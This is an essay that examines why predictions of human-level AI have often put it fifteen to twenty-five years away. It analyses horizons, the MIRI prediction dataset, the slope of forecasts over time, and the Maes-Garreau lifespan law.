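# The fifteen-to-twenty-five-year horizon in predictions of human-level AI

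## Early predictions and how their distance in years is measured

Human-level AI is a machine able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Scientists, novelists and journalists have been predicting its arrival since the first electronic computers, and many of them have put it about two decades away, whether they were writing in 1960 or in 2010. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, summarise a 2012 study in which more than a third of the dated predictions were for a year 15 to 25 years ahead. If the predicted distance stays the same as decades pass, most of the early dates must have been wrong, and the distance may depend more on the forecasters than on the machines.

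The horizon of a prediction is the number of years between the date someone makes it and the date it names, so a person who said in 1960 that AI would arrive in 1980 gave a horizon of twenty years. If that person has a rolling horizon, it stays at twenty years, and they would say 1990 when asked again in 1970. If they made a fixed-date forecast, they would still say 1980, and the horizon would have shrunk to ten years. A forecaster's median year is the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to have arrived, and a group's median year is the middle answer among its members.

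Forecasters differ on what counts as the arrival of human-level AI, and few of the early ones defined it carefully. Armstrong and colleagues use "AI" for a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's, which is close to the definition above. In a study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) argues for defining the target by what machines can do rather than how they do it, partly because capabilities are probably easier to predict, since economic incentives favour the result more than any one method.

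### A sample of predictions, checked at the source

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest well-known prediction with a date. Turing (1950) dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in "about fifty years' time" a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This is a lower bar than human-level AI, because a program could fool three interrogators in ten for five minutes and still be unable to do a person's job.

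The best guide to the predictions of the next two decades is a second study, Muehlhauser (2016), which examined the original texts of many famous forecasts in context. Some were as bold as their reputation. In 1959 I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided one was built in the next hundred years at all, which Good thought more likely than not. In 1962 Good reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then be many times more expensive, a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that, and the machine, once educated, could design its own successor. Good guessed that all this would happen by about 1978, at a cost of around half a billion dollars, give or take a factor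 of ten. In 1965 Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and by 1970 the estimate had become 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, which is well above human level.

The most quoted line from this period comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In context, it is less clear what he was forecasting. Langlois (2002) recounts in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon was replying to the editors of a volume on the future of business, who had asked whether machines would manage the corporation, and that his essay described an economy in 1985 in which people still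 had plenty to do. They would keep the jobs where they had a comparative advantage: work on rough ground, some face-to-face services, and some kinds of problem-solving that no one had reduced to a routine. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon had human-level AI in mind.

The doubt seems fair, but it doesn't settle the matter. Comparative advantage concerns who is *relatively* better at a task, so a manager who types faster than the secretary may still do well to leave the typing to the secretary. Machines able to do every job could leave some jobs to people for the same reason. Simon was clearly optimistic elsewhere; in a 1957 talk, he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years.

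Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was vaguer about dates. In 1961 he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, so the outer limit of that forecast turned out to be 55 years. "Within a generation", he wrote in 1967, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

A prediction attributed to Minsky has a much shorter horizon, but it is the least trustworthy in the sample. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of reaching that level it would be a genius. Other researchers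 told Darrach that this was somewhat wishful, and many replied, "Give us 15 years."

Minsky immediately denied the quotation in writing, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that the laboratory had been changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and had never demonstrated anything. Muehlhauser also notes that Darrach misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". None of this proves that Minsky said nothing of the kind. Minsky later said he had shared the AI pioneer John McCarthy's view that the work might take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no printed record of this account from before 1981. Still, the three-to-eight-year figure is too unreliable to use as evidence of what AI researchers believed in 1970, and it continues to appear in the literature.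 Armstrong and colleagues cite Darrach's article as their example of the claim that AI was just around the corner.

### Platt's remark

By the 1990s people were joking about the failed dates, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was aware of this. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His target was again higher than human-level AI. It was also broader, since he would have counted a computer network that "woke up", people so closely joined to their computers that they became superhuman, or a biological improvement of the brain.

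Straight after the forecast comes an aside in brackets. Charles Platt, Vinge reports, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. To avoid what Vinge called a "relative-time ambiguity", the next sentence names actual years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The ambiguity is that "within thirty years" never goes out of date. Someone who repeats it in 2003 has moved the deadline by ten years without changing a word. A named range can't slide in that way, and Vinge's runs out at the end of 2030. (Later in the same paper Vinge wishes for a thousand years' distance from these events "instead of twenty", so even there the horizon was not quite steady.)

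Vinge's only source for the remark was a private communication from Platt. Others have since turned it into Platt's law, the half-joking rule that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast, and critics still use it, most prominently against a forecasting model from 2020. As a description of the early record it is loose. The horizons in the sample look like this:

| Forecaster | Year of speaking | What was to arrive | Year named | Horizon in years |
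|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A machine that fools three interrogators in ten for five minutes | About 2000 | About 50 |
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1979 (range 1972–1989) | 20 (13–30) |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any work a person can do | By 1980 | Up to 20 |
| Good | 1962 | A machine at Newton's level, then an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
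| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Perhaps 25–30 |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (range 1984–2004) | 24 (14–34) |
| Minsky, according to Darrach (denied) | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | 3–8 |
| Other researchers, according to Darrach | 1970 | The same | 1985 | 15 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | 12–37 |

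Nobody on the list before Vinge said thirty years. Several of the entries are also hard to turn into a single number. "Within twenty years" gives a latest date, not a best guess, and Good's 1965 sentence implies only that the median year was no later than 2000. Plotting such statements on a graph requires choosing a year for each, and the choice affects the result.

### The slope test

The graph shows each prediction as a point, with the year it was made on the horizontal axis and the predicted year on the vertical axis. Three hypothetical forecasters, who each make a prediction in 1980, 1990 and 2000, illustrate how to read it.

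| Year of speaking | Ada's date | Ben's date | Cleo's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2000 | 2020 | 2040 |
| 1990 | 2010 | 2020 | 2035 |
| 2000 | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Ada has a rolling horizon of twenty years. Her predicted date moves one year later for every year that passes, so the line through her points has a slope of 1. Ben makes a fixed-date forecast, so his line is flat. Cleo's date moves earlier by five years per decade, which gives a negative slope. In 2000, Ada and Ben both say that AI is twenty years off, and someone who heard them only that year could not tell which of them always says so. A single prediction is enough to measure a horizon, but measuring a slope requires predictions from different years.

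The arithmetic is short. If the line is

*predicted year = a + b × year of speaking*,

then subtracting the year of speaking from both sides gives

*horizon = a + (b − 1) × year of speaking*,

so the horizon changes by *b* − 1 years for every calendar year. Ada's does not change, Ben's shrinks by one year a year, and Cleo's shrinks by one and a half. Slopes between 0 and 1 are possible too. At a slope of 0.5 the date keeps receding, but only half as fast as time passes, and a horizon of twenty years runs out after forty. Above 1 the horizon grows. Good's central guesses went from 1979 to 1994 between 1959 and 1970, fifteen years of slippage in eleven years, for a slope of about 1.4. Some of that may be a change of target, from a useful artificial brain to an ultraintelligent machine, and a later date for a harder goal is no retreat.

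When a graph pools many people's predictions, a slope near 1 shows that the group's dates have receded, but it doesn't show why. Suppose each person makes one prediction, for a date twenty years away, and never changes it. The pooled slope will be 1 even though no individual has moved a forecast. Predictions are also limited to future dates, since nobody in 1990 predicts that AI will arrive in 1980. As the years pass, the early dates drop out, which alone tends to tilt the line upwards.

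### Public statements and surveys

The points on such a graph can come from public statements or surveys. Public statements are predictions that people chose to make in talks, books and interviews. The main collection of them is the MIRI dataset, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which commissioned it. In a survey, researchers ask a chosen group one question and count all the answers, including those of people who would never have volunteered a date.

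Dated predictions are not a random sample of early opinion. Most early publications in AI, Muehlhauser notes, don't say how soon human-level machines would come, and sceptics may have had less reason to write on the subject. Those who did comment often gave no year that could be plotted. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered what people would do if machines became smarter than they were, and said this bridge was "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it". When Minsky and McCarthy argued the optimistic case at a panel in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Neither Shannon nor Pierce appears on the graph, while Good could appear four times.

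In the earliest known survey, conducted in 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie collected answers from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence in twenty years or less, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent in more than fifty years, the most distant option offered. The median answer was therefore between twenty and fifty years.

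Surveys have their own weaknesses. Michie's respondents apparently did not say how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey on the question until 2005, so public statements are nearly the only data for those three decades. The two kinds of data also overlap. Of the 65 forecasts in a cleaned version of the MIRI dataset, 23 come from interviews in 2011 and 2012 in which Alexander Kruel asked everyone more or less the same questions, almost as in a survey.

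### Four views of the record

Readers have drawn four conclusions from this record. Some think forecasters choose the distance for psychological reasons, since fifteen to twenty-five years is near enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it. Others think people predict that AI will arrive just early enough for them to live to see it. A third group thinks the predictions are too few, and too haphazardly collected, to show any law. A fourth group thinks a constant distance can be a sound forecast, because someone who gives an event the same chance of happening every year should keep naming the same horizon until it happens.

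## The view that psychology sets the distance

The best-known evidence that predictors favour a particular distance comes from the MIRI dataset. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it by searching the literature for statements about the future of AI, and found 257, going back to the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used "prediction" loosely enough to include philosophical arguments that a machine without a body can't think, so only 95 of the 257 named a year.

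### Turning a sentence into a year

Very few of the 95 forecasters gave a year by which they thought AI had an even chance of arriving, so Armstrong read extracts from the sources and reduced each prediction to a single "median" date. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He counted each survey as one prediction and used the date given by its median expert. Some forecasters had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence. Armstrong left those dates unchanged because there were few of them, and about as many were for AI below human level as above it. He had to use judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean a range or a deadline.

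In a blog post of August 2012, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong described some of these choices as "somewhat arbitrary". He also put the data online. In *AI timeline prediction data* he invited readers to work out their own medians from a copy without his, and to settle their criteria beforehand. (One of the 95 predictions was his own. In 2007 he had put AI in 2207, and by 2012 he no longer stood by it.)

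The coding rules can shift a horizon by decades. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts, a research group that later cleaned the data, notes that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, yet the midpoint rule can place them fifty years apart. Vinge's 1993 forecast could yield three horizons. "Within thirty years" gives 30 years if it is read as a deadline and 15 if it is read as a range, while the years he named, 2005 to 2030, have a midpoint 24 years ahead.

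### A third of the predictions

Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34 per cent) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39 per cent). Twelve of the 95 predictions were for a date more than 75 years ahead. Excluding those, Armstrong counted 40 per cent between 15 and 25 years ahead and half between 15 and 30. The paper's abstract gives the most common range as 15 to 25 years, but the counts in the text start at 16, presumably because the bars on the graphs are five years wide.

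Armstrong and Sotala took the similarity between expert and amateur predictions as a hint that both groups arrive at their dates by similar psychological processes. That inference no longer holds, because Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the labels did not separate experts from non-experts. The labels don't affect the overall share of predictions that were 16 to 25 years out, which was 34 of 95, or 36 per cent.

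The claim about experts grew stronger although the numbers did not change. The body of the paper calls the expert figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range, but the conclusion says they are "systematically preferring" it. The 2014 follow-up, which used the same 95 predictions, describes "a strong tendency".

"Weak" seems the right word. When Armstrong first looked at the data in August 2012, he had in mind a stereotype of 20 to 30 years. That didn't quite fit, but he found that 15 to 25 years did. The paper that followed tested 15 to 25 years as one of two "folk theorems". A range fitted to the tallest bars of a graph will always appear to contain many predictions, so a fair test would need new ones. Armstrong also ran no formal statistics, explaining that with so little data they would give only "a spurious feeling of certainty".

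The other 64 per cent of predictions fall outside the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year range. Armstrong and Sotala stress how badly the experts disagree, with some predictions fifty years apart. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that everyone says twenty years. At most, the data support a pull towards twenty years that affects some forecasters, with many others unaffected.

### The motive

The proposed explanation for the pull is reputation. Forecasters who predict AI in about twenty years gain credit for working on something that will matter, and they will be, in Armstrong's words, "safely retired" by the time anyone can prove them wrong. A five-year prediction could be tested while they were still working, and few people would care about a prediction for two centuries from now.

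The most quoted version of this view comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human abilities. Bostrom writes that in the 1940s people already expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since receded by one year per year, a slope of 1. He calls two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change", partly because it may be about as long as the typical forecaster has left to work.

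Bostrom also gives a reason unrelated to reputation. Most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and those that will reshape the world in less than fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. A forecaster who sees no prototype of human-level AI therefore has good grounds for ruling out the next fifteen years, but twenty years leaves time for a series of breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine now. Someone could honestly reason this way, and would keep arriving at about twenty years as long as no prototype appeared.

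Horizons alone can't show whether a forecaster's reasoning is honest or self-serving, but comparing them with career stage might. If forecasters want to be retired before the date arrives, a researcher of 35 should name a more distant year than one of 60, other things being equal. Armstrong and Sotala didn't compare horizons with the years left to retirement (their life-expectancy test concerns a different conjecture). AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and their horizons, which counts against the retirement explanation. The self-serving motive also fits journalists and novelists poorly, since they have no AI career to make relevant. In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts finds only weak evidence that people choose a fixed distance because such predictions are exciting and hard to verify.

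The published dates could also be early even if every forecaster were sincere, because people who expect AI soon may be more likely to speak up, as one reader of Armstrong's post suggested.

Sotala followed this up in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), using Michie's survey from the early 1970s. When Sotala sorted the public predictions into the survey's classes, Michie's respondents were clearly more pessimistic than the public predictors, and only one of them had chosen ten years or less. He called this a single data point, and Michie's options were too coarse to reveal a peak at any particular distance. Still, the result suggests that the public record depends at least as much on who speaks as on how they want to be seen.

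### Why expertise may not help

A forecaster's wish to be relevant can influence a predicted date more when the forecaster knows little that would help determine the date. Armstrong and Sotala use research into when experts perform well to argue that AI forecasters are in this position.

Much of this view goes back to *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992), which tried to reconcile two bodies of work. Researchers on decision-making had found that experts make flawed judgements, while cognitive scientists had found them superior to novices in nearly every respect. Shanteau pointed out that the decision researchers had mainly studied experts in fields that deal with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while the cognitive scientists had mainly studied experts in stable fields such as physics. On this account, an expert's competence depends partly on whether the task suits expert judgement.

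Experts tend to do well at tasks that recur, that they can break into parts, and that give them quick feedback. Human-level AI will be achieved for the first time only once, and nobody has an agreed list of its parts. Armstrong and Sotala think feedback matters most, and most AI experts get none on the dates they predict. The only feature of the task that Armstrong and Sotala count as clearly favourable is that people expect and tolerate errors.

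Experts can improve their chances by changing the task. They can split up the problem, build a model and fit it to whatever data exist, or make interim predictions that can soon be checked. Some of the forecasters in the dataset did so, but surprisingly many did not. The paper cites Good's 1962 prediction and Armstrong's own from 2007 as examples of dates based simply on the forecaster's feelings.

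These features of the task give good reason to expect the dates to be wrong, but much weaker reason to expect them to be twenty years away, since people without feedback could just as well settle on five years or two hundred. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, points out that the list of features also doesn't show how much harder AI is to forecast than anything else. A lack of feedback could explain how the habit of predicting AI in about twenty years survived for sixty years, but not why people settled on that number.

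Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish two kinds of progress. One, which they call "grind", is hard work and money applied to a problem that people already know how to attack, and it is fairly predictable. Managers are often good at estimating how long other people's projects will take. Even video games, which require plenty of invention, usually come out reasonably close to their planned dates. The extreme case is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, where the efforts of many engineers average out into a smooth curve.

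Insight is much harder to predict. The paper's example was the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The paper asked how anyone could estimate when a proof would come, and suggested only that the problem's age meant it probably wasn't close to being solved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026, fourteen years after the paper. The proof ran to 17 million lines in a language that lets computers check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

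Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012 that AI forecasters don't know which insights are missing, whereas mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis at least knew what they had to prove. Many forecasters avoid this difficulty by assuming that no insights are missing. They choose a level of computing power, often an estimate of the brain's, and use Moore's law to find the year when hardware will reach it. Armstrong and Sotala accept this reasoning only from someone who has shown that AI needs no new ideas, and they found that forecasters often skip that step. Forecasters also choose the level of computing power themselves, so a bias towards a particular date could affect their choice, perhaps without their noticing.

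### What the 2014 paper added

The follow-up by Armstrong and colleagues contained no new dated predictions, but it measured how widely the predictions varied. Leaving out dates after 2100, they found a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years, and concluded that the predictions seemed "little better than random guesses". The figure appears to describe the predicted dates. If so, some of the spread could come from when the predictions were made. If everyone between 1950 and 2012 had said "twenty years", the dates would have run from 1970 to 2032.

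Most of the paper is case studies of five famous predictions. Two of them, the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer program can't truly understand language and Steve Omohundro's claims about the drives that advanced AI would develop, have little to do with dates. The other three are relevant to how experts go wrong.

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues think this was a reasonable belief. The organisers had a long record of getting results by building simple models of complicated problems. Computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly skilled people, and there was no obvious reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder. The organisers were sincerely extrapolating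 from real successes, and they chose a deadline that all of them could expect to live through, so the reputational motive does not explain their prediction.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked the field in 1965. He described a cycle in which early success leads to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly expected the optimism of the day to fade. By any reasonable standard, the authors write, people at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group more. (Dreyfus went too far as well, suggesting that digital computers might be close to their limits.)

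The inventor Ray Kurzweil did receive feedback on his predictions, but Armstrong and colleagues concluded that he made poor use of it and that his model of steady exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his judgement. They divided the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers found 42 per cent true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. All three cases show overconfidence, but none shows a preference for twenty years.

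### The predictions that had already failed

The cluster in the 2012 data could also have arisen because forecasters were converging on a date around 2030. Most of the predictions were made in the decade or two before the study, so their horizons would be close to twenty years even if no one had a habit of saying "twenty years". These forecasters would be keeping to a fixed date, like Ben in the earlier example, rather than moving it back as Ada does.

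In an online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, a reader suggested that an expert consensus might be forming and that non-experts might be following it. Armstrong replied that forecasters very rarely cited one another and that he had seen no sign of a consensus. The reader answered that people can absorb each other's views without citing them, and proposed waiting to see whether predictions made in the 2020s and 2030s still clustered around 2040.

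Old predictions are a quicker check, because a recent consensus can't explain a habit that already existed in the 1960s. Armstrong and Sotala therefore picked out the 15 predictions whose dates had passed, most of them made before the "AI winter" of the eighties and nineties, when interest in the field slumped. They found an "uncanny similarity" between the graph of these predictions' horizons and the graphs for experts and non-experts, and thought it "not unlikely" that recent forecasters were repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

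The comparison is weak evidence. A prediction made in 1960 could have failed by 2012 with a horizon of up to about fifty years, but one made in 1990 could have failed only if its horizon was about twenty years or less. The failed predictions therefore had to have short or medium horizons, whatever the habits of the people who made them. Most of the other predictions do too, so some similarity was guaranteed. The 15 failures are also part of the larger set they were compared with.

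AI Impacts takes the objection further with an imaginary case. The version below uses slightly different dates. Every ten years, one person says that AI is ten years away, another says twenty and another says thirty. By 2012 their predictions stand as follows:

| Year of speaking | "Ten years" | "Twenty years" | "Thirty years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
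| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, open | 2030, open |
| 2010 | 2020, open | 2030, open | 2040, open |

Habits never change in this world, and each horizon makes up a third of all predictions. Of the six failures, however, three had a horizon of ten years, two of twenty and only one of thirty. When habits stay constant, then, the failures should have shorter horizons on average than the whole collection. For the two to match, the forecasters of 2010 would have to behave quite differently from everyone before them. If there were nine of them, six would have to say ten years, three twenty, and none thirty. A close match is therefore evidence that habits changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. It isn't strong evidence either way, though, because there were only 15 failures and the comparison was made by eye.

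Armstrong had partly anticipated the problem. He wrote that the failed predictions included no very long horizons because nobody in the data before the 1990s had predicted AI more than fifty years ahead. He suspected that early sceptics called AI impossible instead of giving a distant date, and so were left off the graph. But 26 early forecasters, all respondents to Michie's survey, had chosen more than fifty years. Their answers are missing from the data because the coding rule reduced the whole survey to one median answer.

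Michie's survey also shows that looking only at failed predictions can mislead. By 2012, forty years later, only the 17 answers of twenty years or less had clearly failed. Someone who saw only those would conclude that computer scientists in the early 1970s expected human-level AI within two decades, when most respondents had chosen fifty years or more. Almost three quarters of the answers had still not proved wrong when Grace (2015) wrote *Michie and overoptimism*.

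A sounder method is to compare all the early predictions with all the late ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this with the cleaned data and found that horizons from before and after 2000 had similar distributions. This is some support for a stable distance, though most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, which is a short period in which to detect a habit. All six predictions from before 1980, however, had horizons below the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time if early and late forecasters had the same habits.

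## The view that forecasters place AI within their own lifetimes

According to the Maes-Garreau law, forecasters expect human-level AI to arrive while they are still alive to benefit from it, and perhaps only just in time. The idea began with an observation about some computer scientists who hoped to live forever. If it is right, the predicted date depends on the forecaster's age, whereas if forecasters simply have a habit of saying "twenty years", a student and a retired professor should name the same date.

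### Where the law came from

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues were keen on mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer. The copy could move to new hardware when the old machine became obsolete, so uploading seemed to offer a kind of immortality. Nobody knew how to do it, but these colleagues believed they could persuade the first superhuman AI to develop the method immediately, so they only had to stay alive until that AI existed.

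Maes collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find and compared each date with the year the person making it would turn seventy. She presented the comparison in a 1993 talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", at a festival in Linz. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, describing the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*, wrote that the two years matched for every person on her list.

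Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can now tell how remarkable the match was. If her colleagues were all about 45 and all expected uploading in about 25 years, the match was a single coincidence. It would be hard to explain except by their lifespans if their ages ran from 30 to 65 and the older ones predicted earlier dates. How she chose people also matters, because someone who expects uploading a century after their own death has little reason to talk about it in public.

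The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while reporting for his book *Radical Evolution*. He suggested that once people can imagine a technology as achievable, whether AI or something else, they tend to predict that it will arrive within their own lifetimes.

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned these hunches into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay on his blog The Technium. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly sets it one year before the end of the person's life expectancy, so for someone born in 1950 who expects to live to 80, it is 2029. He states the law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

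Kelly and a research assistant collected all the dated predictions they could find for the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine, and charted them against the forecasters' birth dates. Half the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100, which is weak support for a law about "most" predictions. Readers who knew the forecasters' work also criticized the list's quality. For instance, it gave 2004 as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction, although he had spread his probabilities across the whole twenty-first century and beyond.

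Kelly proposed a second explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so picture future technologies in a world where they are still alive. He supported this with a list of things that forecasters expected by about 2040, when most people born in the post-war baby boom would be dead. Besides the Singularity, the list included a peak in world population and the Chinese economy overtaking the American one. A wish to survive can't explain those two forecasts, because neither event would save anyone's life. However, anyone looking for forecasts that share a round date can easily find several.

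### "Within a lifetime" and "just in time"

People use the law's name for two different claims. Kelly claimed only that most hopeful predictions fall before the forecaster's death, so a thirty-year-old who expects AI in five years fits the law as well as one who expects it in forty-nine. Maes observed something much more specific, that her colleagues' dates fell close to the end of a normal lifespan.

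Armstrong and Sotala tested the "just in time" claim and found that the data do not support it. In their account, a forecaster fits the claim perfectly if they expect AI in the year of their expected death. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the claim similarly, as saying that forecasters are strongly biased towards dates near the end of their lives, and repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding.

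The fear of death explains Kelly's claim better than it explains Maes's observation. Someone who hopes that AI will save them should be at least as pleased by a date ten years away as by one forty years away, and they are less likely to die before the nearer date. Their hope therefore sets a latest acceptable date but gives them no reason to predict a date close to it. Something else must push predictions later if they cluster just before the forecaster's death. Perhaps forecasters know that the technology is very hard to build, and so choose the latest date they can bear.

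### Forecasters of thirty and of sixty

The lifespan law and a constant horizon can produce the same prediction. Suppose four people predicted in 2012 when human-level AI would arrive, and each expected to live to 80. The table shows the year each would name if they all said "twenty years" and if they all expected AI at the end of their own lives.

| Age in 2012 | Year named with a constant twenty-year horizon | Year named under the "just in time" lifespan law | Difference in years |
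|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2032 | 2062 | 30 |
| 45 | 2032 | 2047 | 15 |
| 60 | 2032 | 2032 | 0 |
| 75 | 2032 | 2017 | 15 |

The forecaster of sixty names 2032 either way, and so tells us nothing about which habit is at work. The forecaster of thirty is far more informative, because the two dates are thirty years apart. Under the lifespan law the horizon is

*horizon = expected age at death − present age*,

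so it shortens by one year for every year of age. With a constant horizon, age makes no difference.

The two habits also differ when the same person forecasts again. A person's expected year of death hardly changes as they get older, so someone who follows the lifespan law keeps predicting about the same date, while someone with a constant horizon keeps moving the date later.

If forecasters as a group are always about sixty, because older ones retire from the debate and younger ones age into their place, the lifespan law implies that their average horizon will always be about twenty years. The law could therefore produce the same receding dates that other writers attribute to a fondness for saying "twenty years". It would produce a range of 15 to 25 years only if most forecasters were between 55 and 65, so checking this explanation requires knowing how old they were.

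### Lifespans in the public record

Sotala made the first check on the MIRI dataset in the online discussion of Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions*. He found 65 predictions of human-level AI for which he either knew the forecaster's age or could be sure that the forecaster would be dead by the predicted date. If everyone lives to 80, 31 of these predictions put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 put it later. Some people had made several predictions, so he also did a count using only each person's earliest. Of the 46 people in that count, 19 expected AI within their lifetime. Neither count reaches the majority that Kelly's wording requires.

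A reader pointed out that the law is mainly about dates close to the limit, so Sotala posted the gap between the predicted date and the expected year of death for 37 forecasters. For anyone who had already passed 80, he used their current age as their life expectancy. Grouped into ranges, the gaps look like this:

| Predicted arrival of AI | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|
| 31 to 41 years before expected death | 3 |
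| 21 to 30 years before | 3 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| Up to 10 years before, or in the same year | 9 |
| 1 to 10 years after | 5 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
| 21 to 40 years after | 2 |
| More than 40 years after | 8 |

Only six of the 37 gaps (16 per cent) are five years or less in either direction. The median forecaster expected AI two years after their own death, which is close to what the law predicts, but the gaps vary widely. The middle half run from ten years before death to thirty years after it, and the most extreme forecaster put AI 184 years after death.

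Nineteen of the 37 forecasters named a date after they expected to be dead. This is stronger evidence against the idea that a wish for survival shapes the predictions, because a hope of rescue should have led them to name a date within their lifetimes.

The largest group in the table, the nine people whose predicted dates fall in the decade before death, is weak evidence for the law because such a group would appear even if nobody thought about dying. Someone of 55 who says "twenty years" out of habit names a date five years before their eightieth birthday, and public forecasters are often middle-aged. Another reader asked what share of the dates would fall within a lifetime if ages and horizons were paired at random. Sotala's impression was that the real share was roughly what chance would give, though he did not calculate it.

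The same reasoning explains the one hint of the law that Armstrong saw in the graph. He thought fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely than others to predict AI just within their lifetimes, though he called the effect very weak. For a fifty-year-old, that means predicting AI in 25 to 30 years, a horizon that is common among forecasters of every age. Sotala also noticed that younger people were more likely to expect AI within their lifetimes. A constant horizon would produce this pattern, since twenty years is well within a thirty-year-old's life expectancy but longer than most seventy-five-year-olds will live. Under the "just in time" law, the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the forecaster's expected death should be the same at every age.

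Kelly's version depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. If everyone lives to 100, as Kelly assumed for his own list, about 27 of Sotala's 37 forecasters would be alive on the date they named, compared with 18 if everyone lives to 80. On Kelly's assumption, then, "most" is true of the MIRI data, and by a larger majority than in his own list. But this is better evidence that the claim is loose than that it is true. A 50-year-old forecaster who lives to 100 satisfies it with any horizon under 50 years, and most horizons in the dataset are shorter than that, whatever the forecaster's age.

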